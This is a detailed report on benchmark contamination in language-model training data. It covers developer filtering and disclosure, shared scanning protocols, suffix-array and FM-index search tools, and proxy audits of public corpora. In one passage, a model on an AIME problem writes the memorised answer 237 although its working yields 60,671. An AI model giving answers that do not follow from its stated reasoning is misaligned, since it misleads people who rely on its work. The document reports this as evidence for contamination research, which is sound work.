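All three companies could supply the information but did so only when asked. Some developers may therefore stay silent out of neglect, although 21 others received the same request and still failed. Reporting has shown little sign of progress since. The 13 companies that fell short on overlap in the 2025 transparency index included OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, which had passed a year earlier, and Google and DeepSeek, which had not. The index covered newer models and used its own standard, so the two results are not directly comparable.

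### The shared protocol

Zhang and colleagues also designed a protocol meant to make the developers' figures comparable. Every developer would run the same test, and the training data would never leave the developer's machines.

An outside party publishes the test sets and the scripts. The developer runs the first script, which loads every 13-gram from the test sets into memory and marks each one it finds in the training data. It then scores each test item by whether it has any match, what share of its 13-grams matched and what share of its tokens matched. The developer sends these scores to the outside party, which combines them into figures for each benchmark and publishes only those figures.

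Scanning the data takes the most computation, since training sets often run to several terabytes. Once the outside party has the item scores, it can try different thresholds without asking for another scan.

Unlike OpenAI's search for GPT-4, the script also scores the question and the answer separately. An item counts as a likely overlap only if at least 80% of the tokens in each lie inside a match, though the matches may come from different pages. A number cannot contain a 13-gram, so a mathematics question with a numerical answer could never count as a likely overlap, however often it appeared in the data with its solution.

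Almost all the developers were willing to share a contamination score for each item, provided they did not have to identify the items. Outsiders can calculate a contamination rate from anonymous scores, but they can't compare the model's accuracy on clean and contaminated items, which they need to do to judge whether contamination raised its benchmark score. One developer went further and shared the matching n-grams. Another ran only an early version of the script, which gave a yes or no for each item.

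Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others adopted the protocol. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of incentives. Writer disclosed that its data overlapped with 13 test sets, but a competitor with twice as much overlap could appear less contaminated by disclosing nothing.

### Filtering and testing at Anthropic

Anthropic failed the 2024 survey but has since described its filtering in some detail. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the report it published about the new model, lists three filters that it applied to the training corpus.

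The first method looks for exact copies. Anthropic removed any document that contained five or more question-and-answer pairs from its benchmarks. This works well against a page that reproduces a multiple-choice test in bulk, but a blog post that quotes four questions with their answers would stay in the corpus.

The second filter is for longer test items. Anthropic split all the documents and evaluations into 20-grams and dropped any document with more than 40% overlap with an evaluation. It did not say what the 40% is a share of. If a 2,000-token page quotes a 50-token question in full, the page's 1,981 20-grams include all 31 of the question's. That overlap is 100% of the question but less than 2% of the page, so the filter would remove the page if the 40% is a share of the question and keep it if the 40% is a share of the page.

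Changing even one token in the middle of the fifty-token question breaks 20 of its 31 20-grams and leaves 35% intact, which is below the threshold on either reading. In a 500-token item, the same change breaks only 20 of 481, so the filter is much better suited to the long items for which Anthropic intended it.

The third filter relies on canary strings, unique markers that some benchmark authors place in their files so that developers can recognise and exclude those files. Anthropic dropped documents that contained one. Zhang and colleagues point out that many benchmarks have no canary string, that people who copy the questions can easily leave it out, and that the original source of a question never had one.

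After filtering, Anthropic ran text searches for questions and answers from the benchmarks it reports. It found low contamination "for many evaluations", including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. It gave no percentage for any benchmark.

Anthropic also reported that some questions from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, had passed through all three filters. In one case the model reached the fraction 27903/32768 and had to add the numerator and denominator. The sum is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct answer to the question but does not follow from its working. Anthropic then searched the corpus and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers generated by models.

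An outsider could have noticed the impossible sum, but only Anthropic could trace it to the documents responsible. The reworded questions are unsurprising, because string filters of this kind remove few semantic duplicates. The model-generated answers fit a 2023 warning by Sainz and colleagues that developers were increasingly training on text written by other models, and that a contaminated model could pass on its contamination through such text.

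Later cards give less space to decontamination. Anthropic covered it in less than a page in its card for Claude Opus 4.6, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on it. That card's general description of the training data mentions cleaning and filtering methods, "including deduplication and classification", and lists synthetic data from other models among the sources.

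For Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, Anthropic put more effort into testing whether contamination had affected the scores. According to the notes on that card in *Benchmark Contamination*, Anthropic accepted some leakage as inevitable and chose a method for each benchmark. For SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in software, it had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's fixes with the official one and rate how likely it was that the fix had been memorised. OpenAI's 2026 audit of one version of SWE-bench found that leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

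According to *Section 6* of the same notes, pass rates stayed stable however strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious fixes, and Mythos Preview kept its lead. These results are moderately good evidence that memorisation doesn't explain the lead. However, a model that has memorised the idea behind a fix could implement it with different code, and the rating model might not flag it.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on the original questions from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, and on altered versions of similar difficulty. The model scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions. Memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern. For MMMU-Pro, another test with images, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data, could not easily make equivalent new questions, and left the result out of the system card.

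### Tests newer than the training data

Developers can also avoid searching the training data for test questions by using questions that did not exist when they collected the data. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 69.3 for its predecessor. It rules out contamination on the grounds that the exam took place in March 2026, after the model's data cutoff. Readers can look up the exam date, but they have to trust Anthropic on the cutoff and on whether it also applies to data added late in training. Still, this claim is much easier to believe than a claim to have filtered out an old exam completely.

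The protection is temporary. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include the same exam. A high score from that model would need a search or a different test to support it.

OpenAI has used dates in a similar way for GPT-6 Astra. A model tested on its ability to find old security flaws may have already read about them. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an internal OpenAI evaluation, dated June to August 2026, as an answer to this objection. In a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also clarified which of its tests of whether the model behaves as intended (alignment evaluations) were built after training. These choices reduce the risk of contamination on the new tests but not on the public benchmarks. Outsiders cannot run an internal test, so they depend on the developer for the questions as well as the score.

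### What a reader can rely on

Developers have good reason to check for contamination themselves. Only they can search every stage of training, and removing test questions makes a benchmark score more accurate even if no one can verify the removal. Some have also published unfavourable findings. OpenAI dropped a BIG-bench score, and Anthropic withheld its MMMU-Pro result and published an example of its model reciting an answer. Readers can generally believe such admissions, because a developer has little reason to invent them.

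A clean result deserves more caution. It means that one rule found no match in the data that the developer searched, and that data is often only part of the corpus. The reports described here differ widely in what they cover:

| Model | Data searched | Benchmarks with overlap figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining | 6 of 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Pretraining | 15 |
| Qwen2 | Pretraining and post-training | 8 of 14 |
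| Palmyra X (Writer) | Pretraining and instruction data | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "Training corpus", stages not named | None |

In the table, only Alibaba and Writer clearly searched the data used after pretraining, which is the data that most resembles a benchmark. Both published their figures after researchers asked for them. OpenAI and Meta published theirs without being asked and did not search that data.

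Overlap figures can also mislead when a developer reports them for only some benchmarks. Alibaba gave none for six of the 14 test sets on which it reported Qwen2's results, so readers cannot tell whether those six were more or less contaminated than the other eight. Filtering is also incomplete, because a developer can remove only the benchmarks it has thought of. Sainz and colleagues consider it unrealistic to avoid contamination completely, since nobody can predict every dataset that researchers will later use as a test.

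Zhang and colleagues would let each developer choose its own benchmarks and method, and they compare overlap figures to confidence intervals. That comparison is a little generous, because a confidence interval can be recalculated from the data, while nobody outside Alibaba can recalculate the overlap for Qwen2. Writer comes closest to a reproducible report, because the script it used is public. A reader could run that script on an open corpus to learn what it catches and misses, but would still have to trust that Writer ran it on all the data it claimed to have searched.

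This dependence on trust also hurts honest developers. Critics accused OpenAI of giving its o3 model an unfair advantage on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a dispute that outsiders could not easily settle, because tests of the model's behaviour leave too much room for doubt. If OpenAI was right, it could not prove this without letting someone else look at the data.

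## How can an outsider search public text for test items?

An outsider who cannot see a closed corpus can search a public one as a proxy. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), by the creator of the search engine infini-gram, says that openly released text collections "give us some proxy" for the data behind frontier models. Ordinary tools fail on files this large, so an auditor needs a search engine built for the purpose.

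In a proxy audit, the auditor chooses the corpora, prepares the benchmark items, searches the corpora for them and reads the matching pages. The auditor then labels each item clean or dirty and compares the model's scores on the two groups.

### Choosing the corpora

The corpora have to fit the model's data cutoff, the date after which the developer collected no more text. If a closed model has a stated cutoff of March 2025, a match in Common Crawl's June 2025 crawl proves little unless the page is dated before the cutoff, because the page may have gone online in May. A match in the January 2025 crawl shows that the text was online in time. A corpus can also end too early. The Pile, which ends in 2020, cannot contain questions written in 2023.

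Xu and colleagues built infini-gram mini, which covers more recent text than the other public search engines described here. In July 2026, its *API Endpoint* documentation listed the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the seven Common Crawl crawls from January to July 2025, about 83 terabytes (TB) of text in all. For the model with the March 2025 cutoff, the auditor would search the Pile, DCLM-baseline and the first three crawls. DCLM-baseline ends in 2022, and although the 2025 crawls include many older pages, they don't include those that appeared in 2023 and had vanished by 2025.

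An outsider needs to search more than one crawl, because each captures a different part of the web. According to Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public bulletin of results, 0.7% of GSM8K items were dirty in the April 2025 crawl and 74.2% in the May crawl. The crawls in the bulletin also end before the knowledge cutoffs of newer models. Claude Fable 5.1's cutoff, for example, is eleven months after the last crawl listed.

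The original infini-gram covers older text but includes some complete training corpora. In June 2026, infini-gram's *API Endpoint* listed the training data of three open models from AI2 (two versions of OLMo 2, and OLMoE), along with DCLM-baseline and four earlier collections: Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents a third tool, which indexes ten corpora totalling more than 35 TB, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama and The Stack, a collection of computer code. It uses Elasticsearch, a search engine that keeps a list of the documents containing each word, like the index of a book. The tool can also count features of a whole corpus, such as repeated documents. About half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, so a single leaked question may appear there many times.

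Elazar and colleagues used the tool to look for 82 test sets in four of the corpora. They counted an item as contaminated only if one document contained all its input fields, such as both sentences that a model has to compare. In 15 of the test sets, at least 5% of items counted as contaminated in at least one corpus. This rule is stricter than the 50-character test that Xu and colleagues use, because it misses an item if one word in any field has been altered, but neither rule checks for the answer.

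### Finding a string in terabytes of text

Reading tens of terabytes of text from beginning to end for every query would take far too long, so search engines build an index first. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) used a suffix array in *Infini-gram*. A suffix is the text from any starting point to the end, so "nana" and "ana" are both suffixes of "banana". A suffix array puts all the suffixes in alphabetical order and stores each one's starting position.

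The table shows this for "banana", where # marks the end of the text and sorts before every letter. The last column gives the letter that precedes each suffix in the text, which matters only for the compressed index described later.

| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | 7 | a |
| 2 | a# | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana# | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana# | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana# | 1 | # |
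| 6 | na# | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana# | 3 | a |

Suppose the auditor searches for "ana". All suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the program can find them the way a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It opens the list in the middle, decides which half to keep, and repeats until it reaches rows 3 and 4. The string "ana" therefore occurs twice, starting at letters 4 and 2.

The method stays fast on a huge corpus because each step halves the part of the list left to search. Searching a trillion entries takes about 40 steps. Each step reads one entry in the list and the text it points to, so a search takes about 80 reads from disk. Infini-gram counts a string in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

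The disadvantage of a suffix array is its size. Over plain text, it stores a five-byte position for each one-byte character, so the text and index together take about six times the space of the corpus. Liu and colleagues reduced this by indexing tokens instead of characters, at seven bytes per token. The index for DCLM-baseline, which has 4.3 trillion tokens, would still take about 30 TB, compared with 16.7 TB for the text.

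Xu and colleagues instead used an FM-index, a structure biologists use to search genomes. It stores the last column of the table (a, n, n, b, #, a, a) and discards the original text, which a program can rebuild from that column. The column compresses well because the index gives common letters short codes.

To find "ana" in an FM-index, the program starts with the last letter and works backwards:

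1. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a".
2. The letters before those rows are n, n and b, so two of the rows have an "n" in front. They hold the first and second n in the column, which correspond to the first and second rows that begin with "n", rows 6 and 7.
3. Both of those rows have an "a" in front. These are the second and third a in the column, which correspond to the second and third rows that begin with "a", rows 3 and 4.

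The result is the same two rows as before. The method works because the rows that begin with a given letter are sorted by what follows it, and the column lists that letter's occurrences in the same order.

The FM-index saves more space by storing only one in every 32 starting positions and working out the others. For example, if it stored the position of row 5 but not of row 3, the program would use the same rule to step back one letter at a time, from row 3 to row 7, then row 4, then row 5. Row 5 starts at letter 1 and is three steps back, so row 3 starts at letter 4. The program rebuilds the page around a match in much the same way.

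These extra steps slow searches. In Xu and colleagues' trials on DCLM-baseline, infini-gram mini took 1.7 seconds on average to count the occurrences of a 50-character string and 4.5 seconds to rebuild a 3,000-character extract.

### What an index costs

Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 TB of text in about 50 days of work for one machine with 128 virtual processors. The index takes up 20.1 TB, or 44% of the size of the corpus. They split the text into 75 parts, so 75 machines could have indexed it in 19 hours. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 TB, would take 1,200 machine-days.

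Consider a hypothetical training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, at four bytes of text per token:

- Text: 15 trillion × 4 bytes = 60 TB
- Time: 60 TB × (49.8 machine-days ÷ 45.6 TB) ≈ 66 machine-days
- Index: 60 TB × 0.44 ≈ 26 TB

Storage is also affordable. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* estimates that keeping a suffix array for all of Common Crawl on rented disks would cost $560,000 a month. If that array is six times the size of the text, the 26 TB index would cost about $2,500 a month at the same price per terabyte. A company that can train a model on 15 trillion tokens can easily afford this, so the cost of indexing is a poor reason to refuse a search of its own corpus.

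### Preparing and sending the queries

Before a search, auditors usually normalise the text by removing differences that don't matter, such as the spaces and symbols that OpenAI stripped out when it checked GPT-4. OpenAI could change both the test items and the training data, but an outsider who uses a ready-made index can change only the items. Infini-gram mini finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, so a heading in capitals on a web page will not match the same words in lower case in a benchmark, and a curly apostrophe will not match a straight one. The auditor can strip out any labels that the benchmark adds and try several versions of each item, but each version requires more queries.

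Xu and colleagues used only the test portion of each benchmark and sampled 1,000 items if it had more. If a benchmark had several subjects, they sampled from each in proportion.

Counting the 40 or so substrings of a fifty-word question in DCLM-baseline would take 70 seconds if an auditor sent the queries one at a time. A thousand such questions would take about 19 hours, though sending several queries at once can shorten this.

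Infini-gram is much faster, but it converts each query into tokens and finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries. A query that starts or ends mid-word may therefore return nothing, so auditors should search for runs of whole words.

Exact-match indexes also have no equivalent of the "skip budget" that Meta used for Llama 2. The skip budget let a match continue past a limited number of differing tokens (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025, *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*).

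Exact matching misses paraphrases and translations, and it is especially weak for code, because a programmer can rename every variable without changing what the program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace, an exact-match tool built on infini-gram, on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below a rival method's. Each new name broke the snippet into short pieces that also occurred in many other files.

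A low contamination rate on a programming benchmark is therefore weaker evidence than the same rate on a reading test. One remedy is to compare the structure of programs instead of their text. Cheng and colleagues describe a study that did this by converting programs into syntax trees, which are diagrams of how a program's parts fit together. This would help an auditor judge a suspicious page, but only after the auditor has found it.

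Auditors should avoid sending a private benchmark to a public search service, since that reveals the questions to whoever runs the service. An auditor with enough disk space can instead download Infini-gram mini's indexes and search them privately.

### Reading the matching pages

A count shows that a string occurs in the corpus but not why. Infini-gram mini can return up to 10,000 characters on each side of a match, so an auditor can check whether an answer key appears further down the page.

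When Xu and colleagues used a language model to sort their dirty items, they chose each extract by searching for the item's rarest substring, because a common phrase might have led to an unrelated page. The table gives the full results, as shares of the dirty items:

| What the extract contained | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the benchmark's format | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
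| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False positive | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The columns add up to only 97% or 98%, so the sorting seems to have left a few items unassigned.

One test item asks which of four animals a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on. A research paper in the Pile rewords the question as a statement that names the correct option, the gecko. A model could learn the answer from that statement, but a search for the benchmark's own answer format would miss it. Another item, an astronomy question, appeared on a web page with all four options, but the page did not mark the right one.

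False positives are rare because the threshold for a dirty item is high. But the 1% to 3% figure applies only to dirty items, and many others match in part. HellaSwag, a commonsense test, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline, but 341 of the 1,000 sampled were suspicious. The January 2025 crawl contained no dirty items from the programming test LiveCodeBench, but 188 of 880 were suspicious. Standard wording might explain many of these matches, but someone would have to read the pages to find out. The public bulletin gives only the dirty rate, so both benchmarks appear clean.

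The original infini-gram accepts queries joined by AND, so an auditor can search for places where part of a question occurs within 100 tokens of its answer, or up to 1,000 if the auditor changes the setting. This works best for distinctive answers. If either part has more than 50,000 matches, as the number 18 would, the engine examines only a random sample of the documents containing it and may report zero even when the pair occurs. Infini-gram mini cannot run such queries efficiently because it would have to work out the position of every match.

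### Comparing the scores

The proxy auditor can now run the model on the benchmark and compare its accuracy on clean and dirty items. Knowing exactly which items matched is an advantage over the shared protocol described earlier.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 280 are dirty, 580 are clean and 140 are suspicious and left out. The model gets 252 of the dirty questions right, or 90%, and 493 of the clean ones, or 85%. The gap is 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so it is only just larger than chance could easily produce. Many benchmarks are too small or too clean for this comparison. Only three of the 30 questions in AIME 2024 were dirty in the January 2025 crawl, which is too few for a difference in accuracy to mean much.

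Even a clear gap may arise because the dirty questions are easier, as OpenAI suspected of the PIQA items it flagged for GPT-3. The auditor can check this by testing an older model whose training data ended before the questions went online. If the older model also does 5 points better on the dirty questions, those questions are probably easier. If it does equally well on both groups, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation for the newer model's gap.

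Finding no accuracy gap between the dirty and clean items is weak evidence that the model is uncontaminated, because the auditor sorted the items using a public corpus instead of the developer's. Suppose training on a question raises accuracy by 10 points, but the developer's corpus contained only half of the dirty items. The expected gap then falls to 5 points, about the smallest the auditor in this example could detect. The gap would shrink further if the developer's corpus also contained some of the "clean" items, for example from a licensed source.

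### Starting from the model's answer

An auditor using infini-gram has to know what to search for. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built for AI2's open models, instead takes a model's output and looks for passages of it in the training data. The largest model they describe has 32 billion parameters, and its training data totals 4.6 trillion tokens from pretraining, midtraining and post-training.

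OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data, then keeps those made up of the least common words. For a response of 458 tokens, the average length in testing, it keeps 23 stretches. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole exchange. Search and retrieval took about 4.5 seconds.

In one demonstration, an OLMo model solved a problem from the 2024 AIME exam. OLMoTrace found one step of its working, the calculation of the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data. The same line would appear in the solutions to many other problems, so the match isn't evidence of a leak. An auditor would have to open the document and look for the exam question itself. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a matching document as the cause of what the model wrote.

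OLMoTrace is useful for finding leads, particularly when a model gives a correct answer that does not follow from its working. The code is public, but using it this way requires the full training data, which only the developer has for a closed model.

AI2 has since released a newer family of models and their training data, described in its paper *Olmo 3* (2025). AI2 announced that OLMoTrace also works with these models, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In June 2026, however, the original infini-gram did not list their training data, so an outsider who wanted to search that data for a set of test questions would apparently have to build an index.

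### Sharing the results

Much of this work has to be done only once per benchmark, so auditors can save time by sharing results. Infini-gram mini's bulletin gives dirty rates for 24 benchmarks in crawls up to June 2025, and anyone can submit another benchmark for checking.

The CONDA database, which began with a 2024 workshop on data contamination, collects findings from many methods. Contributors name a corpus or model and a benchmark, give the percentage of the benchmark they found to be contaminated, and link to the evidence. Others can discuss an entry before the organisers accept it. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) counts 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets. It reports 432 cases of contamination and 144 where a check found none, but these add up to 576, ten more than the stated number of entries.

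Auditors can use the database to see whether anyone has already checked a benchmark, but they shouldn't compare its percentages. Some entries come from searches of training data and others from tests of a model's behaviour, and Sainz and colleagues call the results "hardly comparable". Any figure above 0% counts as a case of contamination, so a single leaked question counts the same as a fully leaked test set.

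The number of entries for a model depends heavily on how much its developer has disclosed. GPT-3 has the most, with 24 contaminated test sets, largely because OpenAI searched the model's training data and published the results. Claude 3 Opus has one, but Anthropic had published no comparable analysis for contributors to cite, so the lower count doesn't mean that Claude 3 Opus was cleaner.

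## How closely does a public corpus match a closed one?

A search of public text can flag a test item that the developer never trained on, or miss one that the developer did train on. False alarms lower the search's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are in the closed corpus. Misses lower its recall, which is the share of test items in the closed corpus that the search flags. An outsider cannot calculate either number for a closed corpus, but several studies give indirect evidence about both.

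### False alarms

A test item can be on the public web without being in the training data. The developer may never have fetched the page, or may have removed it because it was a duplicate, was poorly written, or contained test questions. Searching a public corpus as a proxy therefore produces more false alarms for developers who filter carefully. When Anthropic's filters delete a copied exam question from its corpus, the copy stays on the web, and a proxy search still finds it.

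The forum post *AgentSeal*, by the makers of an auditing tool of that name, shows how much public text and corpus text can differ. The tool checked the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. It found text from the official fix in a repository other than the original for 234 tasks (32%), but only 12 tasks matched its index of corpus text. That index may cover little of what developers train on, so 12 is probably too low. But 234 could easily be too high, because the copies were undated and some may have appeared after a given model's cutoff. The toolmakers warn against reading the 32% as a contamination rate.

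### Misses

A proxy misses contamination when the test question appears only in text that the developer has and the proxy lacks. A licensed news archive may quote a question, a user may paste one into a chat, or the developer's own models may reword one while generating synthetic data. Questions may also appear in post-training data or in web pages that went online after the last public crawl. Common Crawl captures only part of the public web, so a proxy can also miss pages that anyone could have read.

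Misses are probably growing faster than false alarms. OpenAI now lists partnerships, users and synthetic data among its sources. It listed none of these for GPT-3, and a search of public web text covers them only partly at best. Synthetic text can contain test material, since Anthropic found model-generated AIME answers in its corpus.

More websites are also refusing crawlers, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The effect on an audit depends on which crawlers a site refuses and whether it sells its text. If it refuses every crawler and sells nothing, neither corpus gets the page, so there is no error. If it refuses every crawler but sells its archive to a developer, the proxy will miss any test items in that archive. If it refuses only the developer's crawler, the page may still reach Common Crawl and cause a false alarm, unless the developer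 also trains on Common Crawl. The second case seems the most important for large publishers, since a company that charges for its text has good reason to keep it out of a free corpus.

False alarms may also be increasing, because more test questions are appearing online and some developers filter them out of their training data. This evidence is enough to guess the direction of the change, but not to estimate its size.

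### The same benchmark in eight corpora

An auditor who picks a different public corpus can get a very different answer. The table gives the dirty rates from Infini-gram mini's bulletin, as percentages of the items checked:

| Corpus | SQuAD | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2.8 | 13.2 | 1.8 | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DCLM-baseline | 40.1 | 28.4 | 34.1 | 15.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
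| January 2025 crawl | 2.7 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| February 2025 crawl | 33.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 30.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| March 2025 crawl | 10.1 | 12.1 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| April 2025 crawl | 1.5 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 13.4 | 0.7 | 40.0 |
| May 2025 crawl | 2.0 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 13.2 | 74.2 | 40.0 |
| June 2025 crawl | 8.5 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 12.2 | 7.3 | 13.3 |

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, looks almost clean in the Pile and badly contaminated in DCLM-baseline. Xu and colleagues suggest that DCLM-baseline tends to show higher contamination rates than a single crawl because it is larger and selects good pages from crawls spanning a decade. But size cannot explain why SQuAD's rate rose from 2.7% in the January 2025 crawl to 33.0% in the February crawl, which was smaller. SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, and Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions, so the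 rate may depend largely on which Wikipedia pages, or copies of them, a crawl fetched.

GSM8K's rate of 74.2% in May probably has a similar cause, such as one site that held most of the test. MGSM, which translates GSM8K questions into other languages, reached 72.8% in the same month and fell back to 6.0% in June. MMLU's rate varied much less, from 9.0% to 13.5% across the six crawls, perhaps because its exam questions appear on many separate sites.

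Small differences in these figures mean little. The paper by Xu and colleagues reports 27.7% for MMLU in DCLM-baseline, while the bulletin reports 28.4%. For GSM8K in the January crawl, the paper reports 5.5% in one place and 76 of 1,000 items (7.6%) in another.

Since a developer may train on many crawls, an auditor should count an item as dirty if it is dirty in any corpus that fits the model's cutoff. The combined rate will be at least as high as the highest rate for a single corpus, and higher if no one corpus contains all the dirty items. Combining corpora raises recall but also adds false alarms, because the developer may have filtered out many of the pages where the items were found.

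A high match rate also does not necessarily mean an inflated score. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found that low thresholds flagged much of SQuAD and MATH as contaminated, but it found no performance gain on either. The lack of gain on SQuAD is unsurprising if the matches are mostly passages that the test supplies anyway.

### An audit through a search engine

In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) audited models with mostly closed training data without storing a corpus. The audit covered six multiple-choice benchmarks and more than 15 models, including the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families.

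For each test item, they combined the question and its correct answer into one text, filling in the blank if there was one, and used it as a Bing search query. They compared the resulting pages with the query using METEOR, which scores how many words two texts share and counts different forms of a word as matches. They classed an item as contaminated if more than 75% of the query, by this measure, appeared in the right order within a short stretch of a page. This catches copies with a few inserted words, which an exact search would miss.

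They then checked whether the page's address was in Common Crawl's index. Common Crawl adds about 20 TB a month, but a list of addresses takes up only 2.5 TB in all. They limited the search to the years when each developer had collected its data, or to 2017 through October 2023 if they did not know the dates. An address in the index shows that Common Crawl visited the page, but the page may have had different text at the time.

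These are the results for October 2020 to October 2023:

| Benchmark | Items | Found online | Also in Common Crawl | In Common Crawl with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 1,346 | 618 | 616 (45.8%) | 547 |
| MMLU | 13,987 | 4,285 | 4,077 (29.1%) | 3,399 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,172 | 372 | 336 (28.7%) | 283 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1,690 | 1,247 (12.4%) | 1,201 |
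| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 44 | 20 (1.6%) | 17 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 54 | 14 (1.1%) | 14 |

Exam questions spread furthest, because students and teachers share them. For the benchmarks built from exams, up to 21% more of the items had matches in 2020–2023 than in 2017–2020. People wrote WinoGrande's items from scratch, and few of those items had spread.

The table also shows that Common Crawl's index contained a matching page for 6,310 (89%) of the 7,063 items that Bing found online. The share was nearly 100% for C-Eval but only 26% for WinoGrande. Common Crawl is therefore a good proxy for the searchable web when questions are widely copied, but the table doesn't measure how closely the searchable web matches a closed corpus.

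Li and colleagues also tested blocking the web pages that test questions came from, a common way of keeping the questions out of training data. The first release of MMLU included a list of such pages. Blocking those pages would have prevented only 1.5% of the matches, and blocking every site on the list would have prevented 21%. A developer that relied on such a list would have kept most of the copies, so this kind of filtering creates few false alarms when a public corpus is used as a proxy for the developer's own.

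### Did the flagged items raise scores?

Li and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on clean items with its accuracy on items that appeared with their answers. The largest difference was on C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, where Yi 6B, trained on both Chinese and English, scored 67.2% on clean items and 81.2% on contaminated ones. Llama 2 7B, trained mainly on English, scored 2 points higher on the contaminated items, and Mistral 7B scored 1 point lower. This fits the idea that a model benefits only from text its developer collected, though a model trained on little Chinese might also gain less from Chinese text that was in its training data.

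Llama 2 70B scored higher on the contaminated items, by 7 points on HellaSwag, 11 on ARC and 3 on MMLU. Other models scored lower on them, such as Mistral 7B, which did 2 points worse on HellaSwag. This pattern would appear if the proxy matched one developer's corpus better than another's, but it could also be due to chance.

Chance is a serious possibility because the groups seem to have been very small. The scores reported for the basic Llama models on contaminated items are all multiples of 1/110 on HellaSwag, 1/86 on MMLU and 1/60 on ARC. If the denominators are the numbers of items tested, the 11-point gain on ARC has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the HellaSwag gain is only just larger than its own margin. The paper's appendix also gives different HellaSwag scores for Llama 2 70B, with 88.5% on clean items and 87.0% on contaminated ones, which reverses the result.

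### The comparison with Llama 2

Li and colleagues had a rare chance to check a proxy against a developer's search of its real training data, because Meta had published its own contamination figures for Llama 2. They concluded that their results "align well" with Meta's, and the contamination rates do look close. For HellaSwag, *Llama 2* (2023) counts 848 of 10,042 items as dirty, or 8.4%, and Li and colleagues found 8.3%. For MMLU, Meta found 11% and they found 8.7%.

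The HellaSwag figure is uncertain because Li and colleagues describe 8.3% in two different ways. They give it as the rate for 2017–2020, the period they searched for Llama 2, but elsewhere as the increase from that period to the next. The later rate was 12.4%, so an increase of 8.3 points would put the earlier rate at about 4%, half of Meta's figure.

The agreement on scores rests on a misreading. Li and colleagues quote Meta's gains for Llama 2 70B as .0742 on HellaSwag and .0980 on the humanities part of MMLU, close to their own .0726 and .0845. But Meta's table has 7.42 and 9.80 in a column of Z-scores. A Z-score measures how far a group's average lies from the average expected for a random group of the same size, in units of the usual variation between such groups. It is not a difference in accuracy. Subtracting the accuracies in Meta's table gives much larger gains:

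| Llama 2 70B | Meta: dirty items | Meta: other items | Meta: gain | Li and colleagues: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 92.2% | 81.6% | 10.6 points | 7.3 points |
| MMLU humanities | 85.8% | 62.7% | 23.1 points | 8.5 points |

The 8.5-point figure also seems to come from the wrong group. In the appendix, it is the gain on humanities questions found without their answers, while the gain on questions found with their answers is 13.5 points. That is still well below 23.1. The proxy may have mixed up some of the seen and unseen items, but differences in how the two teams ran the tests could also explain the gap.

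Even identical rates would be weak evidence that the proxy flagged the right items. If Li and colleagues had flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag at random, they would have matched Meta's rate almost exactly while sharing only about 70 of Meta's 848 dirty items. They could not measure precision and recall because Meta did not publish its list of items. The comparison therefore suggests that a web search can estimate the contamination rate on two benchmarks, but not that an auditor can use the flagged items to correct a score.

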